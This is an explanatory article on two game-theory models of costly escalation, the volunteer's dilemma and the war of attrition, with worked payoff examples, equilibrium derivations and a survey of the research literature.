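# The volunteer's dilemma and the war of attrition as models of costly escalation

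## Two games about who pays

The volunteer's dilemma and the war of attrition are models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Both describe players who would each do better if somebody else gave way. In the volunteer's dilemma, one player's sacrifice is enough to benefit every player, and each prefers that another make it. In the war of attrition, each player takes losses to stay in a contest, and the last to quit takes the prize.

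### Neighbours in a power cut

The electricity fails in a neighbourhood. The company will send someone to fix it if at least one customer phones, which takes some time and trouble. A glossary entry, *Volunteer's Dilemma*, credits this example to the writer William Poundstone. Suppose there are only two households, Ann's and Bob's. Having the power back is worth U = 10 to each of them, and phoning lowers the caller's payoff by K = 2. Neither can see whether the other has phoned. If both phone, each loses the full K and gains nothing extra. Each cell of the table gives Ann's payoff first and Bob's second.

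| | Bob phones | Bob does not phone |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann phones** | 8, 8 | 8, 10 |
| **Ann does not phone** | 10, 8 | 0, 0 |

A best reply is the action that gives a player the most, given what the others do. If Bob phones, Ann's best reply is to do nothing, which gives her 10 instead of 8. If Bob does nothing, her best reply is to phone, which gives her 8 instead of 0. She therefore has no action that is best whatever Bob does. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, the sociologist Diekmann (1985) identified the lack of such an action as the difference between this game and other social traps.

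A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Two cells of the table are Nash equilibria, the one in which only Ann phones and the one in which only Bob phones. These are pure equilibria, meaning that nobody randomises. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which the other phones. Raub (2022), in *Conceptualizing 'Cooperation' and 'Defection' in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, calls this a bargaining problem. The problem grows with the group, since N players have N such equilibria, each with a different volunteer.

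The table closely resembles that of the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. On a Stanford University page about the game, a driver who keeps going while the other swerves gets 3, and the one who swerves gets 1. Each gets 2 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. As in the volunteer's dilemma, each player's best reply is to do the opposite of what the other does, and in each of the two pure equilibria one player gets more than the other. The FAO's *Co-ordination and leadership in the unregulated common property* uses two-person chicken to describe how a small group of similar people provides a shared good. The match isn't exact, because a driver who swerves is better off if the other swerves too, whereas Ann gets 8 from phoning whether or not Bob phones.

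If Ann and Bob are strangers in identical positions, it is hard to see how they would settle on one of the lopsided outcomes. They may instead randomise. In a mixed equilibrium, each player randomises between actions that give her the same expected payoff; if one gave her more, she would simply choose it. Phoning gives Ann 8 for certain. Doing nothing gives her 10 if Bob phones and 0 if he doesn't, so if he phones with probability p, she can expect 10p. The two are equal when p = 0.8. Bob's equilibrium probability is therefore determined by Ann's payoffs. Since their positions are the same, Ann also phones with probability 0.8, and the street stays dark with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Each of them expects 8, the same as they would get by phoning for certain.

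### Two birds and one territory

In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, the biologist Maynard Smith (1974) considered two birds trying to settle in an area too small for both. They display at each other without fighting, and the bird that displays longer gets the territory. The prize, V, is the number of offspring a bird can expect in this territory minus the number it could expect in the next best place. The cost is the energy spent displaying and the delay in starting to breed.

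Both birds bear the cost of the contest until one leaves. The winner gets the prize minus that cost, while the loser bears the same cost and gets nothing. A winner that would have stayed another hour does not bear the cost of that hour. If the prize, V, is worth 10 and the flow cost, c, is 1 per minute, a loser that leaves after 4 minutes is down 4 and the winner is up 6. If the loser leaves after 13 minutes, it is down 13 and the winner is down 3, because the cost to each bird exceeds the value of the prize.

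No single length of display can be right for every bird. If they all leave after 4 minutes, a bird that stayed a moment longer would win every contest. If they all stay for 12, the average bird uses up more than it gains, and one that left at once would do better. In the mixed equilibrium, the birds are again indifferent, here between leaving and waiting. A bird still displaying leaves at an unpredictable moment, at a rate (one-tenth per minute in this example) that makes its rival's expected gain from waiting a little longer equal to the energy the rival uses. The average payoff is then zero, the same as for leaving at once. Maynard Smith pointed out that the prize is only the food's advantage over the alternative. A payoff of zero therefore means that the birds do no better than they would have done elsewhere, not that they burned all the food they were fighting over.

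This game has asymmetric equilibria too. If one bird would stay past the tenth minute whatever the other does, the other's best reply is to leave immediately, and the first bird wins without having to display. The birds need some sign of which one will stay. Maynard Smith showed that order of arrival can provide it, even when it doesn't affect who would win a long display. If the later arrival always retreats and the earlier one would always stay longer than the prize is worth, no bird gains by ignoring the rule. A bird that arrives first half the time then averages 5 per contest instead of zero. The reverse rule, under which the earlier arrival gives way to the later one, is equally stable in the model.

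The volunteer's dilemma and the war of attrition are easy to confuse because in both a player gains when the other gives way. They differ in what a player's sacrifice does. In the volunteer's dilemma, it solves the problem for everyone. When Ann pays for the call, the whole street gets its electricity back, including Bob, who paid nothing. In the war of attrition, it prolongs the contest. When a bird spends energy on another minute of display, its rival must do the same or leave, and only the bird that made the effort can benefit from it. The contest ends when one bird stops displaying.

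Some disputes have features of both games. Bob might leave the call to Ann, for example, and still bear part of the damage after she phones. *Double-Spend Counterattacks* (Moroz, Aronoff and colleagues, 2020) drew on both games to model payment fraud on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) in cases where the victim can strike back.

### Empty threats, last moves and money already spent

So far the players have chosen without seeing each other's choice. Suppose now that Ann decides first, and that Bob knows whether she has phoned before he chooses. Bob's strategy is now a plan for what he does if she has phoned and what he does if she hasn't. Say he announces that he will never phone. If Ann believes him, her best reply is to phone, and Bob gets 10, his highest possible payoff. Neither gains by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

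It is not very believable. If Ann did nothing, Bob would get 8 for phoning and 0 for keeping his word. A textbook chapter, *Subgame Perfection*, describes equilibria of this kind as resting on promises that nobody would honour. A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes them because it requires each strategy to be a best reply from every point the game could reach, including points the players never reach if they follow their strategies. In the only equilibrium that survives here, Ann does nothing and gets 10 while Bob phones and gets 8, so deciding first is worth 2 to Ann.

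Backward induction finds such an equilibrium by starting from the last decision, working out what the player would do there, and then moving back one step at a time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, this is straightforward when the game must end after a known number of moves and each player knows everything that has happened before her turn.

The war of attrition, as the two birds play it, has no last move from which to reason backward. A known deadline provides one. A College of the Holy Cross page on waiting games mentions people who try to win a car by standing with their hands on it longer than anybody else. Suppose the last two contestants are Carl and Dora. The car is worth 10 to each, an hour of standing costs 1, and both know that Carl has to leave for work at six. At five, Dora will certainly stay, since one more hour gets her the car. Carl gains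 nothing by standing for that hour, so he would leave at five. But then Dora is also only an hour from winning at four, so Carl has no reason to stand until five. The same reasoning applies to every earlier hour, so Carl should go home now. This argument depends on both of them knowing about the deadline and on each trusting the other to follow the reasoning. Carl may well stay if he thinks Dora hasn't worked it out.

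A sunk cost is an expense that no present choice can recover. A bird seven minutes into its display has lost 7 whether it stays or goes. The territory is still worth 10 and the next minute still costs 1, so the bird faces the same choice as at the start, and in the theory the seven minutes don't affect its decision. The total cost can therefore exceed the value of the prize without a mistake at any single step. For the same reason, a theorist can't explain a long fight by saying that the parties had already put too much into it to stop. People may well reason like that, but showing that they do requires evidence about people.

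### Where the models came from

Maynard Smith introduced the war of attrition in a 1974 paper that followed from his earlier work with Price. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973), Maynard Smith and Price asked why animals of the same species usually fight "limited wars" that leave neither animal badly hurt. They showed that restraint can benefit the individual animal, whereas biologists had often explained it as good for the species. Their argument assumed that two animals that both hold back can still settle the contest. In the 1974 paper, Maynard Smith sought to explain how they do so when the display reveals little or nothing about who would win a real fight.

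Birds do not calculate, so Maynard Smith treated their strategies as products of natural selection rather than reasoning, and looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy. Such a strategy either does better against itself than any rare variant does against it or, if a variant does equally well, does better against that variant than the variant does against itself. Sigmund's *The Emergence of Evolutionary Stability* traces all of evolutionary game theory to that idea. Economists more often look for subgame perfection, but Moroz and colleagues note that the symmetric mixed equilibrium of the war of attrition meets both standards.

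Diekmann introduced the volunteer's dilemma in 1985 to see how far payoffs alone could explain why bystanders fail to help. In 1968, the social psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had described a "diffusion of responsibility", in which people who witness an emergency with others are slower to see it as theirs to deal with. In one experiment that Behavioral Scientist recounts, 30 percent of participants failed to respond when they were alone, compared with 80 percent of those who sat beside an actor who behaved as if nothing had happened. In Diekmann's game, every witness is relieved if somebody helps, but only the helper takes the risk and loses time. *Let George Do It* starts from a more ordinary case, a public hazard that anyone could report. One call is enough, but if everyone who notices the hazard relies on someone else to call, nobody does.

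### Derivation, experiment and observation

Evidence about these games comes in three kinds, and each is weak where another is strong. A derivation shows what follows if the payoffs are as stated and everyone plays a best reply, but it can't show that anyone does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes equilibrium concepts in economics as "tools for analysis, not predictions of what we expect to observe". A derivation can also give more than one answer, as it does for both games, which have lopsided and mixed equilibria. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026), which builds on the war of attrition, still has to perturb the game slightly to single out one equilibrium.

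Researchers can test the model's predictions in an experiment because they set the payoffs themselves. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, gave students in Mannheim several versions of the game. In the symmetric two-player version, with a benefit of 100 and a cost of 50, the model predicted that half of them would leave the job to the other player. Only 39 percent did. However, the students were filling in a questionnaire and had no real partner, conditions quite unlike an emergency. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that experiments on group size support only part of the model. Each person volunteers less often in a larger group, as the mixed equilibrium implies, but experiments typically don't find the predicted fall in the chance that anyone volunteers at all. Raub interprets the evidence in the same way.

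Observed contests have real stakes, but the observer usually has to guess V and c. Maynard Smith cited a 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish in which contests varied widely in length, and the eventual winner and loser behaved much alike until close to the end. Both findings fit his equilibrium. But contest lengths would also vary widely if some fish were hungrier or stronger than others and nobody had measured the difference.

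## The volunteer's dilemma when everyone chooses at once

Suppose the power cut affects N households instead of two, as in the general form of Diekmann's game. A household that phones still gets U − K, which is greater than zero. A household that does not phone gets U if at least one other household does, and 0 otherwise.

To find the symmetric mixed equilibrium, let every household refrain from phoning with the same probability, q. From Ann's position there are N − 1 others. They choose independently, so the chance that all of them refrain is q^(N−1). If Ann refrains too, she gets U with probability 1 − q^(N−1) and otherwise nothing. She is willing to randomise only if this is worth as much to her as phoning:

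U − K = U × (1 − q^(N−1))

Cancelling U and rearranging gives q^(N−1) = K/U, and therefore

q = (K/U)^(1/(N−1))

The street stays dark if all N households refrain, which has probability

q^N = (K/U)^(N/(N−1))

With U = 10 and K = 2, as before, K/U is 0.2 and the formulas give these probabilities:

| Households | Each one phones | Nobody phones | Exactly one phones | Two or more phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
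| 2 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |

### Why adding people makes failure likelier

Ten potential callers are less reliable than two because of the condition q^(N−1) = K/U. For Ann to be indifferent, the chance that none of her neighbours phones must be 0.2, however many neighbours she has. Her neighbours as a group are therefore as reliable on a long street as on a short one, but Ann is less likely to phone on a long street. The street stays dark only if she refrains as well, which she does with probability 0.2 in a pair and 0.84 on a street of ten. Multiplying these by 0.2 gives the 0.04 and 0.17 in the table. On a very long street Ann almost never phones, and the chance of failure approaches 0.2 without reaching it.

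The probability that nobody volunteers therefore never exceeds K/U, a limit that rises with K. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, considered victims of a theft, any one of whom can spend 25 units to recover 50 for each victim. In equilibrium, the probability that nobody acts is 0.25 with two victims and 0.42 with five.

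Each household's expected payoff remains U − K, or 8, however many households there are. On average, a household gains nothing from being able to leave the call to somebody else, because the risk that nobody phones cancels the gain. Ann could get 8 without any risk by always phoning. But if every household did that, each would do better by leaving the call to the rest, so universal phoning is not an equilibrium. The mixed equilibrium is also fragile. As long as the others keep to their probabilities, Ann averages 8 whether she phones always, never or one time in six, so she has no incentive to phone with exactly the equilibrium probability.

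A longer street is dark more often, but its households are no worse off than those on a short one, since each also makes the call less often. However, their total payoff falls further short of the best possible total. If exactly one of ten households phoned, their payoffs would add up to 98. In the mixed equilibrium they expect 80. About 16.4 of this shortfall of 18 comes from the times when nobody phones, and only about 1.6 from unnecessary calls. With two households the shortfall is just 2, and more than half of it comes from unnecessary calls.

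Diekmann considered "superrationality" as a way out. Superrational players assume that people in identical positions will reason their way to the same strategy, so each picks the strategy that would be best if everyone used it. On the street of ten, each household would phone with probability 0.35 instead of 0.16. The chance that nobody phones would be only about 1 percent, and each household would expect about 9.2, which is more than in equilibrium. But the strategy isn't itself an equilibrium, because a household that expects the others to follow it can refrain from phoning and expect 9.8. Superrationality therefore works only among people who don't act on that opportunity.

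### When volunteering costs some people more

Suppose Bob has to walk to a neighbour's house to phone, so the call costs him 5, while it still costs Ann 2. Ann is indifferent between phoning and refraining only if Bob refrains with probability 0.2, and Bob is indifferent only if Ann refrains with probability 0.5. In the mixed equilibrium, Bob therefore phones 80 percent of the time and Ann only 50 percent, although the call costs her less than half as much.

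Diekmann derived the general result in 1993. Let r be a player's own cost-to-benefit ratio, K/U, which may now differ from person to person. Each player is indifferent when the probability that all the others refrain equals her own r. Let Q be the probability that nobody at all volunteers. Q is the probability that the others refrain multiplied by the player's own q, so Q = r × q, and

q = Q/r

Q is the same for everyone, so a player with a higher r must have a lower q, which means she volunteers more often. We can find Q by multiplying the N indifference conditions together. Each player's q appears in N − 1 of them, so Q^(N−1) equals the product of all the ratios.

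Diekmann gives the example of a person drowning in a lake in front of three bystanders, only one of whom can swim. Suppose a rescue is worth 10 to each bystander, and attempting it costs the swimmer 4 and each non-swimmer 5. The ratios are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. Their product is 0.1, and Q is its square root, about 0.32. The swimmer then jumps in with probability 0.21 and each non-swimmer with probability 0.37.

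This result follows because each person must be indifferent between jumping in and standing by. The swimmer has less to lose by jumping in, so she will stand by only if there is at least a 60 percent chance that one of the others acts. A non-swimmer will stand by at 50 percent. The swimmer and either non-swimmer can rely equally on the remaining non-swimmer, so any difference in their chances of being spared the jump must come from how likely each is to act for the other. Since the swimmer needs the higher chance, the non-swimmer must be more likely to jump than she is.

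The paradox does not hold for all costs and group sizes. If the rescue cost the swimmer only 2, the formula would give her a 1.12 probability of refraining, which is impossible, so there would be no equilibrium in which all three randomise. (Two of them could still do so while the third stood by.) The equilibrium can also disappear as the group grows. If one player has a cost of 4 and the rest have costs of 5, the player with the lower cost volunteers half the time in a pair, 8 percent of the time in a group of four and less than 1 percent of the time in a group of five. In a group of six, the equilibrium no longer exists. The lake is a poor example of when the result holds, because real non-swimmers run a far greater risk than a swimmer does.

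Even where the equilibrium exists, many authors reject it as a prediction. Diekmann thought it unlikely that anyone would behave this way, and gave the example of a cartel in which one firm undercuts the agreed price and any other member can punish it. In the mixed equilibrium, the member with the lowest cost of punishing is the least likely to do it. A theoretical objection is that players can use a visible difference in cost to coordinate, whereas identical players may end up randomising because nothing distinguishes them. In laboratory tests, people with low costs generally volunteer more.

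### Which single volunteer?

If players coordinate, they will presumably reach one of the N pure equilibria, in which one player volunteers and no effort is wasted. When the players are identical, payoffs alone give no reason to pick one of these equilibria over another, since they differ only in who volunteers. Diekmann pointed out that a theory based only on payoffs must therefore select the symmetric mixed equilibrium, the only one in which all players volunteer with the same probability.

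There are also intermediate equilibria, in which any subset of the households can randomise while the rest never call. If everyone expects that only three particular households might call, those three randomise as they would on a street of three, and the chance that nobody calls is 0.09, even with seven other households on the street. The chance of failure in these equilibria depends on how many households the others regard as possible volunteers, which may be far fewer than the number present.

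Unequal costs make it easier to select an equilibrium. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people who can't communicate often settle on whichever solution stands out, and here the lowest-cost player stands out as the volunteer. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached the same answer with a formal theory. For two players, it multiplies the losses each would suffer by departing alone from a pure equilibrium, and selects the equilibrium with the larger product. That equilibrium is safer when each player is unsure what the other will do. With a benefit of 10 and costs of 4 and 5, if the lower-cost player is the volunteer, she would lose 6 by stopping and the other would lose 5 by volunteering unnecessarily, so the product is 30. If the higher-cost player is the volunteer, the losses are 5 and 4, and the product is 20. Diekmann credits Selten with a sketch of a proof that extends the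 result to one low-cost player among any number of equally high-cost ones.

He, Wang and Li (2014), in *Evolutionary Stability in the Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma*, use an evolutionary model in which strategies spread in proportion to their success. One strong (low-cost) player faces several weak ones who all use the same strategy. The equilibrium in which everyone randomises is unstable, because small departures from it grow. Przepiorka and Diekmann treat volunteering by the strong player as the stable outcome, but He and colleagues found that a second outcome can also be stable, in which the strong player never volunteers and the weak players randomise among themselves. Which outcome evolves depends on the starting point. At the lake, the second outcome would have the swimmer watching while each non-swimmer jumps in half the time, so that a quarter of the time nobody does. He and colleagues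 had in mind social insects, where queens police egg-laying in some species and workers do so in others.

*An Evolutionary Analysis of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Myatt and Wallace, 2008) allows both benefits and costs to differ between players. Players revise their choices from time to time, usually choosing a best reply but occasionally making a mistake. These mistakes move the group from one pure equilibrium to another. As mistakes become very rare, the group spends nearly all its time in the equilibrium that is hardest to leave, where the volunteer need not be the player with the lowest cost.

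A two-person example shows how this can happen, assuming that mistakes are much rarer when they lose a person more. The call costs Ann 4 and Bob 5, and having the power back is worth 6 to Ann and 30 to Bob, who has a full freezer. If Ann is the regular caller, she loses only 2 when she fails to phone, so sooner or later she lapses and Bob takes over. If Bob is the regular caller, he would lose 25 by failing to phone. Ann is more likely to replace him by making an unnecessary call, which loses her 4, but even that mistake is rarer than her lapse as the regular caller. Bob therefore does most of the calling in the long run, although each call costs him more. Myatt and Wallace describe such volunteers as "reliable". The more efficient person ends up volunteering if those with lower costs also have more to gain. Myatt and Wallace apply the model to open-source software, where the programmer who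 maintains a piece of code may be the one who depends on it most, even if others could do the work more easily.

### Group size under other assumptions

The finding that larger groups fail more often comes from a game in which everyone knows everyone's costs. *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2025) lets costs vary and makes each player's cost private. Suppose, as a simple case, that each household's K/U is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 and that only the household knows it. Each then phones if its ratio is below some cut-off, x. A household at the cut-off must be indifferent between phoning and not phoning, which requires x = (1 − x)^(N−1). The cut-off is 0.50 for two households, 0.28 for five and 0.18 for ten. The probability that nobody phones is 0.25, 0.20 and 0.14 respectively, so larger groups are more reliable here, because they are more likely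 to include a household for which the call is little trouble. The paradox of unequal costs also disappears, since the households that phone are those with the lowest ratios.

Battaglini and Palfrey showed that when costs are private, the chance of success may still fall as the group grows. But a larger group never lowers anyone's expected payoff, and it raises the expected payoff of people whose costs are high enough. In a very large group, everyone's expected payoff is close to that of a person with the lowest possible cost. Expected payoffs measure members' welfare better than the failure rate, which doesn't include the costs people avoid when they don't have to volunteer.

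*Fact-Finding in Social Networks* drops the assumption that a volunteer always succeeds. Its players are voters who search for a fact and share it with their contacts if they find it. More contacts mean more people searching, but each of them tries less hard. As in the classic result, better-connected voters are less likely to end up informed when a fact usually takes long effort to establish. They are more likely to end up informed when people tend to find the fact quickly or not at all, because the lost effort then matters little.

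Sharing the cost can also reverse the effect of group size. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (Amir, Machowska and Tian, 2025) models a case in which each additional volunteer sharply reduces every volunteer's cost. If the cost is low enough to begin with, larger groups are more likely to succeed. *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) finds a similar reversal by assuming that some players dislike acting on unknown probabilities. The chance of success may fall as a small group grows, but in larger groups success is certain because some members always volunteer.

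### Talking, taking turns and wanting to help

Players in the one-shot game cannot talk to each other, and Diekmann concluded that there is a definite answer to what a rational player should do only if they can communicate freely. Ten households that could talk might draw lots. Each would then expect 9.8 instead of 8, and the household that drew the short straw would have no reason to back out, since it would know that nobody else was going to phone. In larger organisations, members may also exaggerate their costs. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, looked for the best arrangement that gives members reason to report their costs honestly and do what the organisation asks. They found that for large groups, an arrangement based on volunteers comes close to the best possible, and that organisation can bring substantial gains where an unorganised group would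 almost certainly fail.

Players can also share the burden by taking turns when the game repeats. If the power fails every month, Ann and Bob can alternate, and each averages 9. *The infinitely repeated volunteer's dilemma* starts from the conjecture that repeated play makes such turn-taking possible. Amir, Liu and colleagues, in *On the repeated volunteer's dilemma with equal cost sharing*, found that players can always sustain tacit cooperation with one volunteer per round. Cooperation is hardest to sustain with two volunteers and becomes easier as more take part.

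The payoffs also leave out people who would like to be the one who helps. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, add a "warm glow" that a person gets from doing the good deed herself. If the glow at least equals the cost of volunteering, she volunteers even when she is sure somebody else would. Bergstrom and colleagues call such people "let-me-do-it types" and argue that they help explain why Wikipedia and Linux have so many unpaid contributors.

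A few of these people can change the effect of group size without making small groups any safer. Suppose one household in five is of this type, nobody knows which, and K/U is 0.2 for all the others. On a street of five, the others phone less often, so each household's overall chance of phoning stays at 0.33 and failure is as likely as before. On a street of ten with no eager households, each household would phone with probability 0.16 in equilibrium. The 0.2 chance that a household is eager already exceeds this, so the others never phone, and the probability that nobody phones falls from 0.17 to 0.11. On a street of twenty, it is about 0.01.

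## The war of attrition and the dollar auction

A household in the one-shot volunteer's dilemma decides once, whereas a player in a war of attrition decides at every moment whether to stay or quit. The players are again Carl and Dora, the last two contestants with their hands on the car, but this time Carl has no job to go to and the contest has no deadline. The car is worth V to each of them, standing beside it costs each of them c per hour, and both know this.

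### How long the fight lasts

Suppose Dora is wondering whether to stay for a short extra time, dt, which would cost her c × dt. Carl's exit rate, λ, is the probability per hour that he quits, given that he is still there. The chance that he quits during the extra time is therefore λ × dt, and if he does, she wins V. She is indifferent when the cost equals the expected gain:

c × dt = λ × V × dt, so λ = c/V

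As in the volunteer's dilemma, one player's payoffs determine how the other behaves. In the lecture notes *Wars of Attrition*, Levin (2004) shows that when players value the prize differently, each player's exit rate is c divided by the opponent's value.

With V = 100 and c = 5, Carl and Dora each quit at a rate of 0.05 per hour. The contest ends when either quits, so it ends at twice that rate, 2c/V or 0.10 per hour, and lasts V/(2c) or 10 hours on average. Each spends 50 on average, so together they spend 100, the whole value of the car. Each wins half the time, for an average prize of 50, so each expects to gain nothing after costs.

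Individual contests vary widely around these averages. The chance that a contest lasts longer than t hours is e^(−2ct/V). Half end within seven hours. About 37 percent last more than ten hours, by which time the two contestants have jointly spent more than the car is worth. About 14 percent last more than twenty, by which time each has spent more than the car is worth, so even the winner loses overall. Because the exit rates are constant, a contest that has already lasted thirty hours will last another ten on average.

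The average amount each player spends depends only on the value of the prize, not on the hourly cost c. If c doubles to 10, the players quit at twice the rate and the average contest lasts five hours, but each still spends 50 on average.

Maynard Smith reached the same distribution of contest lengths by asking which behaviour natural selection would preserve. When every bird randomises, a rare variant with a fixed limit averages zero, as the others do. But it can't take over, because it does worse against its own kind than the randomisers do against it. If the territory is worth 100 and the variant always leaves after using up 10, two variants average 40 each when they meet, while a randomiser averages about 81 against one of them. Maynard Smith showed that randomisers have this advantage over variants with any fixed limit.

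In 1978 the mathematicians Bishop and Cannings extended the analysis to a more general form of the game. According to *A dynamic programming approach to evolutionarily stable strategy theory* (2016), they found that under suitable conditions it too has exactly one evolutionarily stable strategy, which is to choose a length at random from a particular distribution, and they also studied contests with a maximum length. The Bishop-Cannings theorem simplifies such calculations because it states that every length a stable mixed strategy uses must earn the same payoff against that strategy. *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011), a set of course notes, uses the theorem to derive Maynard Smith's distribution in a few lines.

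Maynard Smith also considered whether a bird should let its rival know how long it means to stay. If announcements could be false, every bird would announce that it was never going to leave. If they had to be true, they would help only the rival. A rival that learned that the bird would leave before the wait outweighed the value of the prize could simply outwait it. If the bird announced a longer stay, the rival could randomise its own waiting time as usual. Birds should therefore display at the same intensity until they leave.

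### When one side gives way at once

As with the birds, no time is wasted if Dora plans to stay as long as it takes and Carl therefore goes home at once. Her plan resembles Bob's announcement that he would never phone, but subgame perfection, which ruled out his threat as empty, does not rule out hers. If Carl unexpectedly stays for an hour, Dora still expects him to leave at any moment, so she expects to win the car by waiting only a moment longer. She would reason the same way after forty hours. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, points out that a player loses nothing by making such a threat in the standard game, because if her opponent quits at once, she gets the same payoff however long she had planned to stay.

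There are also equilibria between these extremes. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, found the full set for a broad class of such games. At most one of the two players can have a positive chance of quitting at the start. If both did, each would do better to wait an instant and see whether the other had quit. After the start, in the version with constant costs, both quit at the rates already derived. If Carl quits at the start with probability 0.4 and otherwise fights on, Dora expects to gain 40, Carl expects to gain nothing, and together they expect to spend 60. Any other probability also gives an equilibrium. So even if both players are perfectly rational and know each other's payoffs, the theory allows an average loss of anywhere from zero to the whole prize.

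With three contestants, one has to leave immediately, unless the last two can settle the matter without a fight. The remaining two would expect to gain nothing from fighting each other, so nobody would pay to wait for the first exit. The result changes if people who quit have to keep paying until the contest is over.

### The player who wants the prize less

The mixed equilibrium is stranger when the players' values differ, because the player who values the prize less can be more likely to win. In Levin's example, the flow cost is 1 and the prize is worth 5 to one player, say Carl, and 10 to the other, Dora. Carl's exit rate is 1/10 and Dora's is 1/5. Dora therefore quits at twice Carl's rate, and Carl wins two times in three.

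The reason is the same as for the swimmer at the lake. Dora gains 10 if Carl quits, so even a small chance of his quitting is enough to keep her in the contest. He must therefore quit slowly to leave her indifferent between staying and quitting. Carl gains only 5 if Dora quits, so she must quit faster to leave him indifferent. Their expected payoffs are then equal, because the average contest lasts 3.3 hours, and Carl's two-thirds chance of 5 and Dora's one-third chance of 10 are both worth 3.3. If the prize became worth 20 to Dora, Carl's exit rate would halve and her chance of winning would fall from one in three to one in five.

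Few theorists take this as a prediction. Levin calls it odd and suggests that a more realistic equilibrium may have the lower-value player drop out immediately. Myatt calls it "quirky" and cites a 1989 paper in which Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson also thought that the weaker player should concede at once.

Players also stop quitting at rates that vary smoothly with conditions if they differ from each other and their payoffs fluctuate at random, as the profits of two competing firms might. Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2022) show in *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty* that, in a mixed equilibrium, such players randomise essentially only at certain isolated levels of the fluctuating variable. Costly fighting can still occur, as in the paper's example of two firms that would get different amounts from closing down.

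### A difference that both can see

The payoffs alone allow many equilibria, so theorists have to add something to the game to choose among them. Maynard Smith added the order of arrival, or prior ownership. Once birds can follow the rule that the first to arrive stays and the second leaves, costly displays of random length are no longer stable.

Suppose again that the territory is worth 100. A bird that follows the ownership rule among birds that randomise averages zero, as they do, so being rare does it no harm. Birds that follow the rule average 50 against each other, because it settles the contest at once, like a coin toss that both sides accept. A bird that randomises against them would average less than 37. It does well as the owner, because the newcomer leaves at once, but as the newcomer it faces an owner prepared to spend more than the territory is worth.

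The solution requires both birds to see the same difference and interpret it the same way. If each believed that it had arrived first, both would stay past the point where the prize was worth the wait. The theory also does not explain which difference the players will use. The reverse rule is equally stable, so the choice between the two rules has to come from history or something else outside the model.

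### Values that only the player knows

Suppose Carl and Dora each know only their own value for the car, v, and the range of values the other might have. Each has a flow cost of 1 and needs a plan, T(v), for how long to stay. In the equilibrium where both use the same plan, people with higher values stay longer.

The plan follows from one more indifference condition. The hazard rate of the value distribution, h(v), measures how likely a value is to lie just above v, given that it is at least v. It equals f(v)/(1 − F(v)), where F(v) is the probability of a value below v and f(v) is the density at v. Suppose Dora's value is v, and the time has come at which people with that value quit. If Carl is still there, his value is at least v. To outlast the Carls whose values are between v and v + dv, she would have to stay for a further T′(v) × dv. The chance that he is one of them is h(v) × dv, and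 outlasting him would be worth v to her. Setting the cost equal to the expected gain gives

T′(v) = v h(v)

For a simple case, let each value be equally likely to be anything between 0 and 10. The hazard rate is then 1/(10 − v), and adding up T′ from zero gives these quitting times:

| Value of the prize to the player | Quits after |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 hours |
| 5 | 1.9 hours |
| 8 | 8.1 hours |
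| 9 | 14.0 hours |

Players do not randomise here, but contests still vary widely in length because the players' values vary. Anyone whose value is above about 8 is willing to spend more than the prize is worth to them if necessary.

Unlike in the previous game, the player with the higher value always wins. The players also waste less. Levin shows that they can expect to pay as much in total as they would in an auction where the winner pays the loser's bid. In this example, they pay 3.3 between them on average, and the prize is worth 6.7 to the average winner, so they keep half of its value.

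This result assumes that both players have the same beliefs about each other and use the same plan, but private information alone does not guarantee that they use the same plan. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, show that the symmetric equilibrium is always one of a continuum. Suppose values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so the hazard rate is 1 at every value. In the symmetric equilibrium, a player with value v stays for v²/2. But it is also an equilibrium for Carl to stay for v² and Dora for v²/4, so that he stays four times as long as she would with the same value. Dora leaves early because she expects Carl to persist, and he persists because he expects her to leave early. Any other ratio is also possible.

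### A small chance that someone never quits

The third method is to suppose that each player might be someone who will never give in. In the earlier game, where Carl's value is 5, Dora's is 10 and both know it, each player now has a 1 percent chance of being stubborn in this way and otherwise behaves rationally. To keep the other side indifferent, Carl must still quit at an overall rate of 0.1 per hour and Dora at 0.2.

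Only ordinary players quit, so the longer a player stays, the more likely that player looks to be stubborn. At their quitting rates, only a stubborn Dora could remain after 23 hours, and only a stubborn Carl after 46. But both sides have to reach this point at the same moment. If Dora's side reached it first, an ordinary Carl would know that he couldn't win and would leave immediately. An ordinary Dora who was about to quit just before that moment would then prefer to hold on, which contradicts the plan.

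To catch up, the slower side, Carl, must therefore quit immediately with probability 0.9, which is large enough to leave only stubborn Carls after 23 hours. Otherwise, they fight at the old rates. Dora now wins about 93 percent of the time instead of 33 percent, and an ordinary Dora expects to gain 9. If the chance of stubbornness is one in ten thousand instead of one in a hundred, Carl quits immediately with probability 0.99. As stubborn players become rarer, the outcome gets closer to instant surrender by the player with the lower value, but if the chance of stubbornness is exactly zero, all the other equilibria are possible again.

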